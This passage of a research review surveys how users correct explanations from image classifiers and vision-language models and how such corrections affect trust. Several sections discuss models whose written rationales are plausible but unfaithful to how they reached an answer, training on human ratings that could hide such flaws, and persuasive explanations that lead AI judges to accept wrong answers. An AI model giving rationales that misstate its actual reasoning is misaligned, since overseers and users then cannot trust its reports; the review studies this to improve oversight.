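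A rationale can also mislead judges that read all of it. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 models an image, a question and a proposed answer, with or without an explanation. The judges rejected 42.4 percent of the wrong answers on average when there was no explanation, 29.7 percent when there was an ordinary justification, and 28.6 percent when there was a reasoning chain. Deliberately persuasive arguments had no greater effect. A justification also reduced the share of right answers the judges rejected, from 23.3 to 12.6 percent, so the problem was hidden in their overall accuracy, which fell by less than 2 points.

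Cai and colleagues separate two possible causes: how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones, and how strict it is. They measure the first as z(W) − z(R) and the second as ½[z(W) + z(R)], where W is the share of wrong answers the judge rejects, R is the share of right answers it rejects, and z converts a share into a position on a normal curve. Explanations made the judges less strict on average, with no clear change in how well they told right from wrong. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation.

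If developers select training data with a judge that can be swayed by plausible text, they will reward plausible rationales for wrong answers. RLAIF-V may be safer because its judge sees one claim at a time rather than the whole argument. People can be swayed too. Participants in the earlier studies missed many planted errors and accepted many wrong answers that came with a rationale. People's advantage over models as judges may have shrunk, but *MJ1* (2026) notes that even Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 matched human preferences only 70 to 76 percent of the time on a demanding test of multimodal judgement.

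In some recent projects, a person audits the rationales. For *Think Before You Locate* (2026), a large model wrote rationales for medical images after seeing the correct region, and one medical expert reviewed 2,000 of them. The expert accepted 98.25 percent. The other 35 contained reasoning errors even though the marked regions were correct, so checking only the answers would have missed them. The paper acknowledges that such rationales explain a given answer and do not record how a model found it.

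## How this compares with correcting heatmaps, concepts and failure descriptions

People corrected models' explanations before models could write them in sentences. Older systems showed a heatmap of the image or a list of scored concepts, which the user then changed. In a more recent system, the user looks at a collection of the model's mistakes and describes what they have in common, without being shown an explanation. Most of these systems are classifiers, which pick a label from a fixed list instead of writing an answer, so their results may not carry over to vision-language models.

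### Marking what the model should ignore

A saliency map is a heatmap of the image regions that most affected a prediction. Suppose a classifier sorts street photographs into "rain" and "no rain". It labels the drying street correctly, but its map highlights a date stamp in the corner, because most of the stamped photographs in its training data showed dry weather. Relying on the stamp is the visual counterpart of a process error, and correcting the label can't fix it because the label is already right.

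Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed explanatory interactive learning for such cases. Their method, CAIPI, repeats a cycle:

1. The program trains the model on the labelled images it has.
2. It picks an unlabelled image, typically one that the model is unsure about.
3. It shows the user the image, the predicted label and the parts of the image that mattered most.
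4. The user corrects the label if it is wrong. If the label is right but some highlighted parts are irrelevant, the user marks those parts.
5. The program turns the marks into new training examples and starts again.

CAIPI uses LIME to find the parts of the image that mattered to the prediction. LIME hides different combinations of parts, records how the prediction changes, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The parts with the largest weights form the explanation.

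The new training examples are counterexamples, which are copies of the image with the marked part changed and the label kept. If the user marks the date stamp, the copies have other stamps or random pixels in its place, all labeled "no rain". The stamp then predicts the label less well, so the model is less likely to rely on it. If the program makes c copies for each marked part, marking three parts adds 3c examples. The method works with any type of model because it changes only the training data.

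In CAIPI, the user marks an explanation only when the label is right. If the classifier had labelled the drying street "rain", the user would correct the label to "no rain" without marking what was wrong with the explanation.

Teso and Kersting tested counterexamples on Fashion MNIST, a set of 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten categories. They added a four-by-four-pixel patch to a random corner of each picture. The patch's shade depended on the category in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A network trained without corrections got 48 percent of the test pictures right. With one counterexample for every training picture, it got 82 percent right, and with more it passed 85 percent. A program made the counterexamples by varying the patch in every training picture, without a person marking anything, so even one counterexample per picture doubled the training set.

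Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, had earlier changed the training loss instead of the data. Their explanations are input gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. The loss is

L = −Σₙ Σₖ y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ².

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where y_nk is 1 if image n belongs to class k and ŷ_nk is the predicted probability of that class. The second term penalises wrong reasons. A_nd is 1 if a person has marked pixel d of image n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so the loss grows when the prediction is sensitive to a marked pixel x_nd, and images without marks add nothing to this term. The third term keeps the model's parameters θ small. Ross and colleagues recommend choosing λ₁ so that the first two terms are about the same size. If λ₁ is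 much larger, the labels have little effect on training and the network does no better than guessing.

The loss penalizes the model for using irrelevant pixels but does not reward it for using relevant ones. The researchers chose this design because the gradient can be small even for a relevant pixel when the model is confident, and nobody knows in advance how large it should be.

They tested the loss on handwritten digits with a similar patch in one corner. Without marks, the network got 99.6 percent of the training digits right but only 55 percent of the test digits. With the patches marked, its test accuracy rose to about 96 percent, the same as on ordinary digits. In a simpler test with tiny coloured images, marks on 50 images (0.2 percent of the data) were enough to make the network switch from one rule to another, as long as every training step included some marked images.

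These results are convincing for a distraction that has nothing to do with the object and sits in a known place. The mistake about the umbrellas is different, because a heatmap shows where the evidence was but not how the model interpreted it. A model would probably highlight the umbrellas whether it took them to be open or correctly saw they were closed, so the user would find the right region highlighted and have nothing to mark. Ross and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that single pixels mean little to people, so gradients can be hard to interpret and marks hard to specify.

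### Marking what the model should use

In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to visual question answering, but told the model which regions were relevant instead of which were not. Their data came from an earlier experiment in which people saw a question and a blurred image, and sharpened parts of the image until they could answer. The resulting maps of sharpened regions covered 40,554 image-question pairs, about 6 percent of the dataset.

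The question answering model first divides the image into candidate regions, such as a box around a person. HINT (Human Importance-aware Network Tuning) gives each region r a human importance score,

s_r = E_in / (E_in + E_out),

where E_in is the average human attention inside the region and E_out the average outside it. The model's own importance score, α_r, is the sum of the gradients of the right answer's score with respect to the region's features. The two scores have different scales, so HINT compares rankings. It looks for pairs of regions that the model ranks in the opposite order to people, and minimises

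L = Σ |α_r′ − α_r| + λ L_task,

where the sum runs over those pairs and L_task is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers.

HINT's main test was VQA-CP, a dataset in which the common answers differ between training and testing. For example, the answer to most sports questions might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in testing. HINT raised accuracy from 39.5 to 46.7 percent on VQA-CP, and from 62.9 to 63.4 percent on the ordinary version of the dataset.

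Selvaraju and colleagues also tried to align the model's attention weights with the human maps. These weights determine how much of each region's features the model passes on to its later layers. This did not help, and accuracy was 39.4 percent, apparently because the later layers could still leave those features unused. The researchers also hid regions one at a time to measure how much each affected the answer. These effects had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with the attention weights, compared with 0.48 for the gradients. A heatmap, like a rationale, can therefore be plausible without being faithful, and correcting an unfaithful heatmap may change the map without changing how the model reaches its answer.

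HINT's own gains may not come from better explanations either. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) repeated the training with irrelevant regions instead of the ones people had found important, and accuracy was within 0.3 percent of the original result. HINT's gains were also mostly on yes/no questions, where accuracy rose by 22 points. It rose by only 3 points on most other questions and fell slightly on questions about numbers. After training, the rank correlation between the model's importance scores and the human ones was still only 0.18.

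An improved answer therefore does not prove that the correction worked by changing the model's reasons. The same problem arose when edited rationales revealed the answer. The patch experiments are more reliable evidence of such a change, because the network could hardly have recovered its normal accuracy while still relying on a patch whose shade was random.

For current vision-language models, *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* proposes a loss that connects places in the image to words. The method takes each visual token at the last layer of the language model and converts it into probabilities for all the words in the vocabulary, as if the model were about to write the next word there. Given a box around an object and a word v that describes it, the loss is

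L = −(1/|P′|) Σ log p(v | s) − (1/|P∖P′|) Σ log(1 − p(v | s)).

The first sum covers the visual tokens s inside the box (P′), and the second covers those outside it. Training makes "cat" more probable for patches that show the cat and less probable elsewhere. The method applies the loss separately to "woman", "blue" and "shirt" in a phrase like "a woman in a blue shirt".

In principle, a user could draw a box around an umbrella and type "closed" to correct both the place and the interpretation. Nobody has tested this, since the boxes came from annotated datasets and not from users responding to mistakes. In tests on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, the method sharpened the maps and reduced hallucination, but it only maintained accuracy in visual question answering. According to the paper, the loss helps a model keep track of what each patch shows and is not meant to teach it new concepts.

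### Setting a concept by hand

A concept bottleneck model first scores human-readable concepts and then predicts from those scores alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one to grade the severity of knee arthritis from X-rays. One part of the model scores ten features of the X-ray, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, and a second part calculates a grade from those scores. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change that score, and the second part calculates a new grade.

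Correcting a concept can change the grade in this design because the image affects the grade only through the concepts. Koh and colleagues contrast it with a model that predicts the concepts and the grade separately from the same image. Changing a concept in that model doesn't affect the grade, just as editing a post-hoc rationale doesn't affect the answer. A model that predicts the grade from both the concepts and the image is more like one that writes a reasoning chain, since the image can still outweigh the edit.

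When the researchers replaced two of the ten scores with the true values, the model's typical error (root mean square error) fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. A program supplied these values, mostly from the readings of a single radiologist. The test therefore gives some idea of what one expert could contribute, but no expert used the model.

The researchers also tested bird photographs, with 112 yes/no attributes and 200 species. They corrected related attributes together, such as all those for wing colour, and accuracy improved substantially only after several such corrections. One reason is that they chose the attributes in random order, so many corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird. They call the results optimistic, because the program never misidentified an attribute and treated all birds of a species as if they looked alike.

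The version that responded best to corrections was less accurate before it received any, misidentifying 24.0 percent of the birds, compared with 17.5 percent for a standard network. Developers also need training images that people have labelled with every concept.

A correct edit can even make the prediction worse. One version of the X-ray model had learned to predict the grade well, but with little weight on matching its scores to the concepts they were named after. Replacing those scores with the true values slightly increased its error. A related problem is concept leakage, in which a score such as "red wing" also carries other information about the species. Setting the score by hand removes that information, which may make the prediction worse.

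*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a way to train models with less leakage. The models' accuracy rose steadily with each group of concepts corrected. As in the 2020 study, a program made the corrections by inserting the true values.

For the drying street, a user could set "open umbrella" to zero if the model had that concept. If the list contained only "umbrella", the user could not express the correction. The user also can't change how f combines the concepts. A model with accurate scores for "closed umbrella" and "wet street" might still predict rain, and the user couldn't fix that without making a score inaccurate.

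### Changing a concept in one part of the image

*Show and Tell* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025) introduces a version that lets users change a concept at a particular place in an image. People don't have to label concepts, because a language model proposes them (4,741 for the large ImageNet collection) and CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image, scores how well each concept fits each part of a training image. The program directs CLIP to each part by drawing a red circle around it, at 49 positions in a grid. The classifier learns to produce a similar map of scores for every concept, reduces each map to a single score, and predicts the label from a weighted sum of these single scores.

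A user can select a region and see which concepts the model found there. To change concept m in that region, the program updates its map c_m to

c_m + βI,

where I is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and β is a positive or negative number. Because the last step is a weighted sum, the effect on each label is easy to calculate.

In the paper's example, the model labelled a traffic light as a parking meter. The region with the lights mainly activated concepts related to signs. Benou and Riklin Raviv increased the activations of "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" in that region, with β set to 1, and the label changed to "traffic light".

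The demonstration is neat, but the researchers had to know the right label to choose two concepts that the model already associated with it. A still photograph also can't show that something can change colour. The paper doesn't report how many errors such edits repair. It does show that a concept layer need not reduce accuracy. On ImageNet, the model got 75.3 percent right without any edits, compared with 74.4 percent for the original network with a similarly restricted last layer.

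With this method, a user can correct a concept in one part of an image, such as "umbrella" in one corner, but the final layer receives only one score per concept. It has no information about where each concept appears or how two of them are arranged, so a user can't teach the model that an umbrella above someone's head means something different from one under someone's arm.

### Describing what the mistakes have in common

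Heatmaps and concept scores both start from one prediction, whereas *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) starts from many. Suppose a rain classifier often labels photographs of dry streets as rainy when people in them are carrying umbrellas. The Clarify interface shows photographs from the "no rain" class, with the correctly classified ones on one side and the misclassified ones on the other. The user notices the umbrellas and completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ____ in it."

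CLIP then measures how well the user's phrase fits each photograph and divides them into those above and below a threshold. The interface shows the two groups, along with a score for how well the phrase separates right predictions from wrong ones, so the user can try another phrase if necessary. Once the user is satisfied, the program divides the training images of that class in the same way, into D₁ and D₂, and retrains the last layer of the classifier to minimise

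max(L(D₁), L(D₂)),

where L is the average loss on a group. The classifier can't achieve a low loss by doing well only on streets without umbrellas, because the group with the higher loss always determines the result.

Twenty-six people without expertise in machine learning used Clarify on two datasets, spending an average of 2.7 minutes on each. In Waterbirds, the classifier has to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds but tends to rely on whether the background is water or land. Users typed phrases such as "forest" and "water". In CelebA, the classifier has to recognise blond hair but tends to rely on gender. The table shows accuracy on all images and on the group where the classifier did worst, such as landbirds on water.

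| Training | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, all | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.4% | 96.0% | 31.1% | 95.4% |
| With equal weight for each class | 48.6% | 95.2% | 65.8% | 93.4% |
| With users' phrases | 69.8% | 84.1% | 83.7% | 93.2% |
| With group labels for the images | 81.3% | 88.1% | 89.2% | 91.8% |

Lee and colleagues report an average improvement of 17.1 percent in the worst group, but the table shows how much this depends on the dataset and the comparison. On Waterbirds, the users' phrases raised accuracy in the worst group by 6 points but lowered overall accuracy by 12. The figures also use each participant's best phrase, which the researchers identified by measuring accuracy on the worst group. Real users would not have those measurements and would have to rely on the score in the interface.

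Even so, this is a lot of improvement for less than three minutes' work. In a larger trial, the researchers themselves used Clarify on ImageNet and found 31 groups of images that the classifier handled badly. For example, it missed sliding doors on cars because most sliding doors in the training data were in buildings. Retraining raised average accuracy on the 31 groups from 21.1 to 28.7 percent and lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 percent.

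Clarify can reveal causes that a rationale omits. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that models almost never mentioned visual cues such as a thicker box, even when those cues changed their answers. A user reading one rationale at a time can't discover this, but might notice it in two rows of images. However, Clarify needs a large set of labelled images, and CLIP has to recognise the feature the user describes. If CLIP can't distinguish open umbrellas from closed ones, the phrase "closed umbrellas" will sort the images badly.

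### Four ways to correct a description

*Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback* (Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues, 2026) is the study that comes closest to comparing types of feedback from real users. Its 149 participants watched short videos and checked a one-sentence description of each; the analysis includes 136 of them. Half of the descriptions were correct, and the rest contained at least one error. Each participant used one of four methods: answering yes or no, selecting the wrong words, replacing the wrong words, or writing freely. They had 30 minutes for up to 100 videos, so anyone who finished all 100 spent at most 18 seconds per video on average.

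Yes/no answers took the least time, followed by selecting words. Replacing words and writing freely took the longest, with no significant difference between them. (The paper reports times adjusted for the length of the video and the number of parts in the description, not plain seconds per video.)

The researchers divided each description into parts, such as the person, action, object and place, and measured quality as the share of parts the participant handled correctly. Free text scored significantly higher overall than the other three methods. In the last quarter of the session, however, people who wrote freely sped up, and their quality dropped below that of people who selected or replaced words. The scoring also somewhat favoured free text, because participants could earn extra points for adding correct details, while a yes/no answer could score only 0 or 1.

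The researchers then trained two vision-language models to judge whether a description was accurate, using 80 videos for training and 10 for testing.

| Feedback | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Yes or no | 80% | 65% |
| Wrong words selected | 80% | 57% |
| Wrong words replaced | 84% | 68% |
| Free text | 90% | 75% |

Free text ranked first for both models, but ten test videos are too few for a reliable ranking. The model also had to decide whether the description was right, but the prompt included the user's feedback on it, which in the yes/no condition was the answer.

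A further experiment suggests that the content of the feedback matters more than its form. When a language model rewrote the word replacements as full sentences, Video-LLaVA's accuracy rose from 68 to 82 percent, higher than with free text. When the language model rewrote yes/no answers as full sentences, accuracy fell from 65 to 26 percent, because it had to make up what was wrong.

An editable sentence may work better than an empty comment box for someone correcting many rationales in a row, because it directs the user to each word. Shahriari and colleagues also found that the quality of word replacements declined less over the session.

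### Comparing the methods

All four methods in that study use text. No study appears to have compared written corrections with corrections to heatmaps, concept scores or failure descriptions on the same task and model. The closest is *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!*, which trained the same model with HINT's attention maps and with SCR, which uses people's written explanations. SCR's results were also within 0.3 percent when the regions were irrelevant. But the two methods train the model differently, and neither has a user respond to a mistake. The following comparison is therefore based on how the methods work and on separate experiments.

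| | Free-text rationale | Saliency map | Concept scores | Failure description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the user sees | One image, an answer and reasons in sentences | One image with highlighted regions | One image and a fixed list of scored concepts | Many images, divided into right and wrong predictions |
| What the user changes | The text, or a comment on it | Marks on regions | A score, in some models for one region only | A phrase that names a shared feature |
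| Whether the output must follow | No, the model can rely on the image instead | No, training only discourages or encourages use of a region | The model must recalculate, but the label may stay the same or get worse | No, retraining only shifts the balance |
| Cases that one correction reaches | One answer, unless the system stores it or trains on it | Later images, usually after marks on many images | One prediction | All training images of a class that fit the phrase, and later images like them |
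| Effort | Finding the error and writing a sentence | Marking regions image by image | Changing a number, after developers have set up the concepts | A few minutes per dataset, plus retraining |
| Errors it can express | False observations, bad inferences, wrong relations, missing knowledge | Reliance on the wrong place | Wrong values for listed concepts | Features that many mistakes share |

The row on effort is the least certain. In the main tests of CAIPI, Ross and colleagues' loss, and the concept bottleneck models, programs rather than people made the corrections, so those papers don't show how long people would take or how often they would make mistakes.

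Text is the best choice for correcting errors in reasoning. If a model detects closed umbrellas and a wet street and concludes that it is raining, its heatmap and concept scores may both be right. A user can write a sentence with the missing fact that people close their umbrellas when the rain stops, which a mask or a score can't express. ReasonEdit can store such a sentence for later images.

The same is true of relations. "The man is holding the umbrella for the woman" is easy to write, but a concept bottleneck model can represent it only if someone has already defined it as a concept, and a heatmap would highlight both people regardless of who was holding the umbrella. Text also lets users raise objections that nobody anticipated, like the health worker's remark that a study had no control group.

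Text is a clumsy way to indicate location. Typing "the second umbrella from the left, behind the cyclist" takes longer than clicking on the umbrella, and the model may pick the wrong one. In the robot tests by Ling and colleagues, a point on the camera image worked better than a detailed verbal instruction when similar objects were close together. If a model relies on a date stamp, the user can write "ignore the date stamp", but no experiment described here shows that this would reduce the stamp's influence as effectively as counterexamples do.

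Correcting a text explanation also affects fewer cases by default. A critique changes one answer, while a two-word phrase in Clarify affects a whole class. Feedback on text can affect more cases when developers train on it, as ILLUME does with rationales that a person has approved, but then one person's comment is only a small part of the training data.

The other weakness of text is that editing it can fail to change the model's answer. Even the medical models tested by Bhowal and colleagues, which followed edits fairly often, did not always give the answer that an edit implied. In a concept bottleneck model, a changed score always enters the calculation because the model predicts from its concept scores alone, without direct access to the image. This also limits the model to what its concepts can express. Caption bottleneck models give written corrections the same direct influence, but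 their predictions are similarly limited to what the caption can express.

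## What correcting does to users' trust

Correcting a model can change how much a user trusts it, whether or not the model improves. Trust is the user's attitude, while trustworthiness is whether the model deserves that trust. *Mapping User Trust in Vision Language Models* (2025) calls trust appropriate when the two match. Reliance is the user's behaviour, and it is appropriate when the user accepts the model's right answers and rejects its wrong ones.

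Suppose the user of the drying-street photograph writes that the umbrellas are closed. The model's answer becomes "No, it isn't raining, because the umbrellas are closed," and the user, pleased that the comment worked, trusts the model more. But nobody has stored the correction or retrained the model. In this invented example, its answers are still right for 80 of 100 new street photographs. The user previously checked every answer and rejected 15 of the 20 wrong ones, but now checks only a few and rejects 5. The user trusts the model more although it is no more trustworthy, and relies on it less appropriately than before. Correcting a mistake can also make the user so suspicious that they start rejecting right answers.

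Users' reported trust in a model doesn't always match how much they rely on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links the claims in a language model's answers about research papers to the evidence for them. The 26 participants reported trusting the model less than they did with an ordinary interface, but they did not rely on it significantly less.

The evidence on how correcting explanations affects users' trust comes from simpler systems that classify images, text or rows of data, and from one text-only language model. None of the studies below measured trust in a vision-language model before and after people corrected its rationales. Research on trust in vision-language models is at an early stage. *Trust in Vision-Language Models* (2025), for example, describes a workshop in which participants reviewed the design of an app for rating a model's responses. They preferred annotating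 individual parts of a graph to rating the whole graph.

### Watching a model learn

Teso and Kersting, who developed CAIPI, argue that trust in a machine depends partly on "directability", the user's ability to take control quickly when something goes wrong. Their questionnaire instead tested whether explanations help people judge what a model has learned.

Seventeen students from an introductory course on deep learning watched a system learn to classify black-and-white images of three by three pixels. An image was positive if both top corners were white. In each of five rounds, the system classified an image and an annotator supplied the right label. The system was wrong three times and then right twice. The students saw this sequence once without explanations and twice with the system's two most important pixels highlighted. The highlights settled on the top corners in the fourth round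 in one version and never did in the other. The table gives the share of students who answered "yes" to each question.

| Explanations | Does it now classify correctly? | Has it learned the right rule? | Would you like to test it on ten more images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% | 82% |
| Settled on the right pixels | 76% | 65% | 71% |
| Never settled | 29% | 12% | 41% |

The images, predictions and labels were the same in all three versions, so the highlights probably caused the differences. But the rise from 35 to 65 percent amounts to only five students, and because every student saw all three versions, they may have judged each one against the others.

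The students' doubts were reasonable as long as the highlighted pixels were the ones the system used, because a system that is right for the wrong reasons is likely to fail on other images. An explanation that highlighted the top corners could have raised trust just as much even if the system did not use those pixels. The students also did not make any corrections themselves, so the questionnaire does not test whether letting users correct a system increases their trust.

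### Correcting boxes around faces

For *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) had 153 people review 90 photographs in three rounds. Boxes marked the faces that a system had supposedly detected. One group only said whether the boxes were right. The other also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, and the researchers told them that the system would learn from these corrections between rounds. A 45-second pause after each round made this story more believable.

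The researchers had drawn all the boxes in advance, so the corrections did not change them. Depending on the condition, accuracy rose from 70 to 90 percent, stayed at 80 percent or fell from 90 to 70 percent. Everyone saw 18 mistakes in total.

People who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, even when its accuracy rose. The effects were modest, with corrections accounting for about 5 percent of the variation in trust and 3.5 percent of the variation in estimated accuracy. The researchers suspect that people remember mistakes better when they have had to fix them. They had expected people who made corrections to trust the system more if it improved and less if it did not. Earlier research on human teams had found that people trust leaders who consider their input and lose trust in those who ignore it.

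The group that made corrections also believed the system was learning from them, which might have affected their trust. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, separated the two factors in an experiment with 107 people, some of them from the 2020 study. The system's accuracy was always 80 percent. Believing the system was learning made no significant difference. People who corrected the boxes were more inclined to think the system had got worse, but their trust was not significantly lower, although the paper's abstract suggests it was. The evidence that correcting images reduces trust therefore comes mainly from the 2020 experiment.

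The same paper reports two experiments with text, on 144 online workers and 94 students. A classifier labelled textbook passages as history or computer science and showed the five words that had influenced it most. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the label and rated the words, and others also picked better words. Trust did not differ significantly among these groups in either experiment.

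Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that choosing words feels less like repairing a faulty machine, because there is no single right list of five words. However, the text classifier explained its decisions while the face detector only drew boxes, so the explanations may have caused the difference. Correcting a rationale about a photograph involves both kinds of task. There is a right answer about whether the umbrellas are open, but choosing the observations that best support the conclusion is partly a matter of judgement.

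### Explanations with and without a way to respond

In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) varied explanations and feedback separately. They ran two experiments with 180 people each, using a text classifier that sorted emails into hockey and baseball. Participants imagined having to sort their boss's inbox and reviewed 20 of the classifier's decisions. Half the participants saw the three most influential words highlighted. In each half, a third could give no feedback, a third could correct the label, and a third could name three words the classifier should use. The researchers told people the classifier would learn from their feedback after all 20 emails.

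In the first experiment, the classifier was weak and got 15 of the 20 emails right. Explanations lowered trust and increased frustration, while both kinds of feedback raised trust and reduced frustration. Trust was therefore lowest, and frustration highest, when people saw explanations but had no way to respond to them. When asked to explain their frustration ratings, 81 percent of the people who saw explanations said the classifier wasn't good enough, compared with 26 percent of those who saw the same decisions without explanations.

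In the second experiment, the classifier got 18 of the 20 right. Neither explanations nor feedback had a clear overall effect on trust, but people who had to name important words without seeing the classifier's own words trusted it less than people who saw no explanations and gave no feedback.

Feedback raised trust in the weak email classifier but lowered it in the face detector. Part of this difference may come from how the studies asked about trust. Smith-Renner and colleagues asked whether people would trust the classifier to sort their boss's emails, which invites them to count on future improvements. Honeycutt and colleagues asked whether the system performed reliably, which concerns what people had already seen. People who gave the weak classifier feedback by naming words also rated it less accurate than people who gave no feedback, even though they trusted it more. Having to correct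 a system may make people notice its faults while giving them hope that it will improve.

### Editing the explanation itself

In the studies so far, users' feedback did not change the system during the session. In *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026), it could. The 43 participants, all students, worked with a neural network that predicted incomes, house prices and heart disease from tables of data, not images. The explanation was a decision tree, a set of yes/no rules such as whether a house exceeds a certain living area. One group could only read the tree. A second could edit it, and the program converted the edited rules into a new network. A third used CoExplain, a version that could also suggest better thresholds or a different arrangement of the rules.

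To make participants disagree with the network, the researchers split each dataset into two parts with different patterns, trained the network on one part and gave participants guidelines based on the other.

| Version | People | Network's accuracy on data like its training data | Network's accuracy on data like the guidelines | Users' success in predicting its house-price outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
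| Read only | 15 | 78.9% | 49.5% | 61.9% |
| Edit alone | 14 | 59.8% | 71.4% | 89.6% |
| Edit with suggestions | 14 | 69.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% |

The last column gives the results when people could see the rules. Those who had edited the rules were much better at predicting what the network would do, unsurprisingly, since it now followed rules they had written. Editing also brought the network closer to their guidelines, although the overall effect on accuracy measured against those guidelines was not statistically significant. On data like the network's original training data, editing alone lowered accuracy by 19 points, and the suggestions recovered about half of that loss.

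The study did not measure trust with a scale, but some participants mentioned it in interviews. One said they could trust the network because its predictions were "in line" with their own. This kind of agreement is weak evidence of trustworthiness, because if a network has learned a user's rules, its predictions will match the user's even when the user is wrong.

*Interactive Reasoning* comes closest to testing how people feel after editing a free-text rationale. Sixteen people edited a text-only language model's reasoning about everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who takes advantage of their hospitality. They edited it once as plain text and once as a tree that flagged where their input would help. On seven-point scales, they rated their sense of control at 5.75 with the tree and 4.19 with plain text, and their confidence in their own decision at 6.06 and 5.06.

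With the tree, seven participants read the final answer more cautiously and seven read it less cautiously, and the average change was not significant. One who became less cautious trusted the answer to reflect their feedback. Another participant thought less of the model for asking so many questions. Dilemmas have no agreed right answer, so the study cannot show which of these reactions was appropriate.

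### From correctable to trustworthy

These studies measured attitudes and, in one case, how well people could predict a system. Whether a model deserves more trust because users can correct its rationales is a separate question. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. Users notice errors in the rationales.
2. Their corrections are right.
3. The model's behaviour changes to match.
4. Users can tell whether it has changed.

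A model becomes more trustworthy when users notice its errors and correct them properly, and those corrections change its behaviour. Users' trust will not increase to match unless they can tell that the model has changed.

### Noticing errors and getting the correction right

People miss many errors even with the image in view, and they may not look for any if they agree with the conclusion. Among the 800 readers in the study by Park and colleagues, trust was closely tied to agreement with the model's verdict (a correlation of 0.82). People who trusted the model more also reported fewer errors (−0.45). These correlations don't show whether trust led people to miss errors or the reverse. Either way, process errors are likely to go uncorrected, because a right answer gives readers little reason to examine the rationale. Of the 16 participants in *Interactive Reasoning*, 11 said they rarely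 or never looked at reasoning chains in everyday use of chatbots.

The best reply is that not every user has to notice every error. If a system stores corrections or trains on them, one attentive user can help the rest. In Park and colleagues' study, 39.4 percent of readers reported an error in a chain with a missing step. If three people read such a chain and noticed the gap independently of each other, the chance that at least one would report it is

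1 − (1 − 0.394)³ ≈ 0.78.

However, 15.5 percent of readers reported errors in chains that had none. By the same calculation, at least one of three readers would report a nonexistent error in about 40 percent of error-free chains. Adding readers therefore helps only if someone checks their reports.

One objection to letting users correct explanations is that their corrections may be wrong, and models often accept wrong ones. Users may also prefer reasons that make sense to them over reasons that lead to accurate answers. In a preliminary study with 14 people, Chen and colleagues found that most preferred rules that followed their own logic, although the guideline rules were more accurate. One participant said that the more she focused on accuracy, the less she used logic.

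However, Smith-Renner and colleagues found that ordinary people's corrections can be quite good. After the experiments, they applied each person's feedback on the 20 emails to the classifier and tested it on new ones. The weak classifier's accuracy rose from 76.5 percent to 83.6 percent with corrected labels and to 86.2 percent with suggested words. The strong classifier started at 94.4 percent and gained only 0.7 points from corrected labels and 1.4 points from suggested words. The feedback was almost equally useful whether or not people had seen explanations.

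Corrections thus help most when the user knows more than the model. That is a reasonable assumption for closed umbrellas, which nearly anyone can recognise, but not for a shadow on an X-ray. The assumption also becomes less reliable as models improve, because users will find fewer real errors but still raise false alarms.

### Whether the model follows

A user's correct comment may change only the text of the rationale, because a model's answer does not always depend on its rationale. Developers can choose a design in which the correction must affect the answer, as Chen and colleagues did by turning the edited rules into a network. Developers of vision-language models can at least test whether changing the rationale changes the answer. But a successful test on one photograph doesn't show that the model will treat the next one differently, so a lasting improvement requires stored corrections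 or training.

A more serious objection to training is that rewarding rationales people like may make them plausible without making them faithful. A person who rates a rationale sees only the image and question x, the answer y and the rationale z, so the rating is a function R(x, y, z) that doesn't take the model's computation as an input. Suppose one model infers from the closed umbrellas that it isn't raining, and another infers it from the bright sky. If both write "No, because the umbrellas are closed", they receive the same rating.

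Training on such ratings could even hide a flaw that users might otherwise notice. If the second model had originally written "No, because the sky is bright", a user could have objected that the sky is often dark when it isn't raining. Once the model has been trained to mention umbrellas, which people prefer, its rationale looks sound, but it may still answer "Yes" when shown a dark, dry evening.

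A reason can increase people's trust even when it has no connection to the answer. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), participants who compared a language model's responses side by side ranked those with a justification as more trustworthy than those without, even when the justification was fake. The difference disappeared when they rated each response separately. That is closer to ordinary use, so a fake reason may have less influence when users see only one answer. The visual persuasion experiment described earlier suggests that training can also make a model's rationales less connected to the evidence.

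The best reply is to have people judge only what they can see, such as whether the umbrellas are closed and whether that supports the answer. A program can then alter the stated evidence, for example by replacing the closed umbrellas with open ones in the image, and record whether the answer changes. Developers would train only on rationales that pass both checks. This would add the information that human ratings lack, although none of the studies described here has tried it with users' corrections. A true but unfaithful rationale still helps a user check the current answer against the photograph, but it gives them no reason to expect the model's next answer to be right.

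### Whether users can tell

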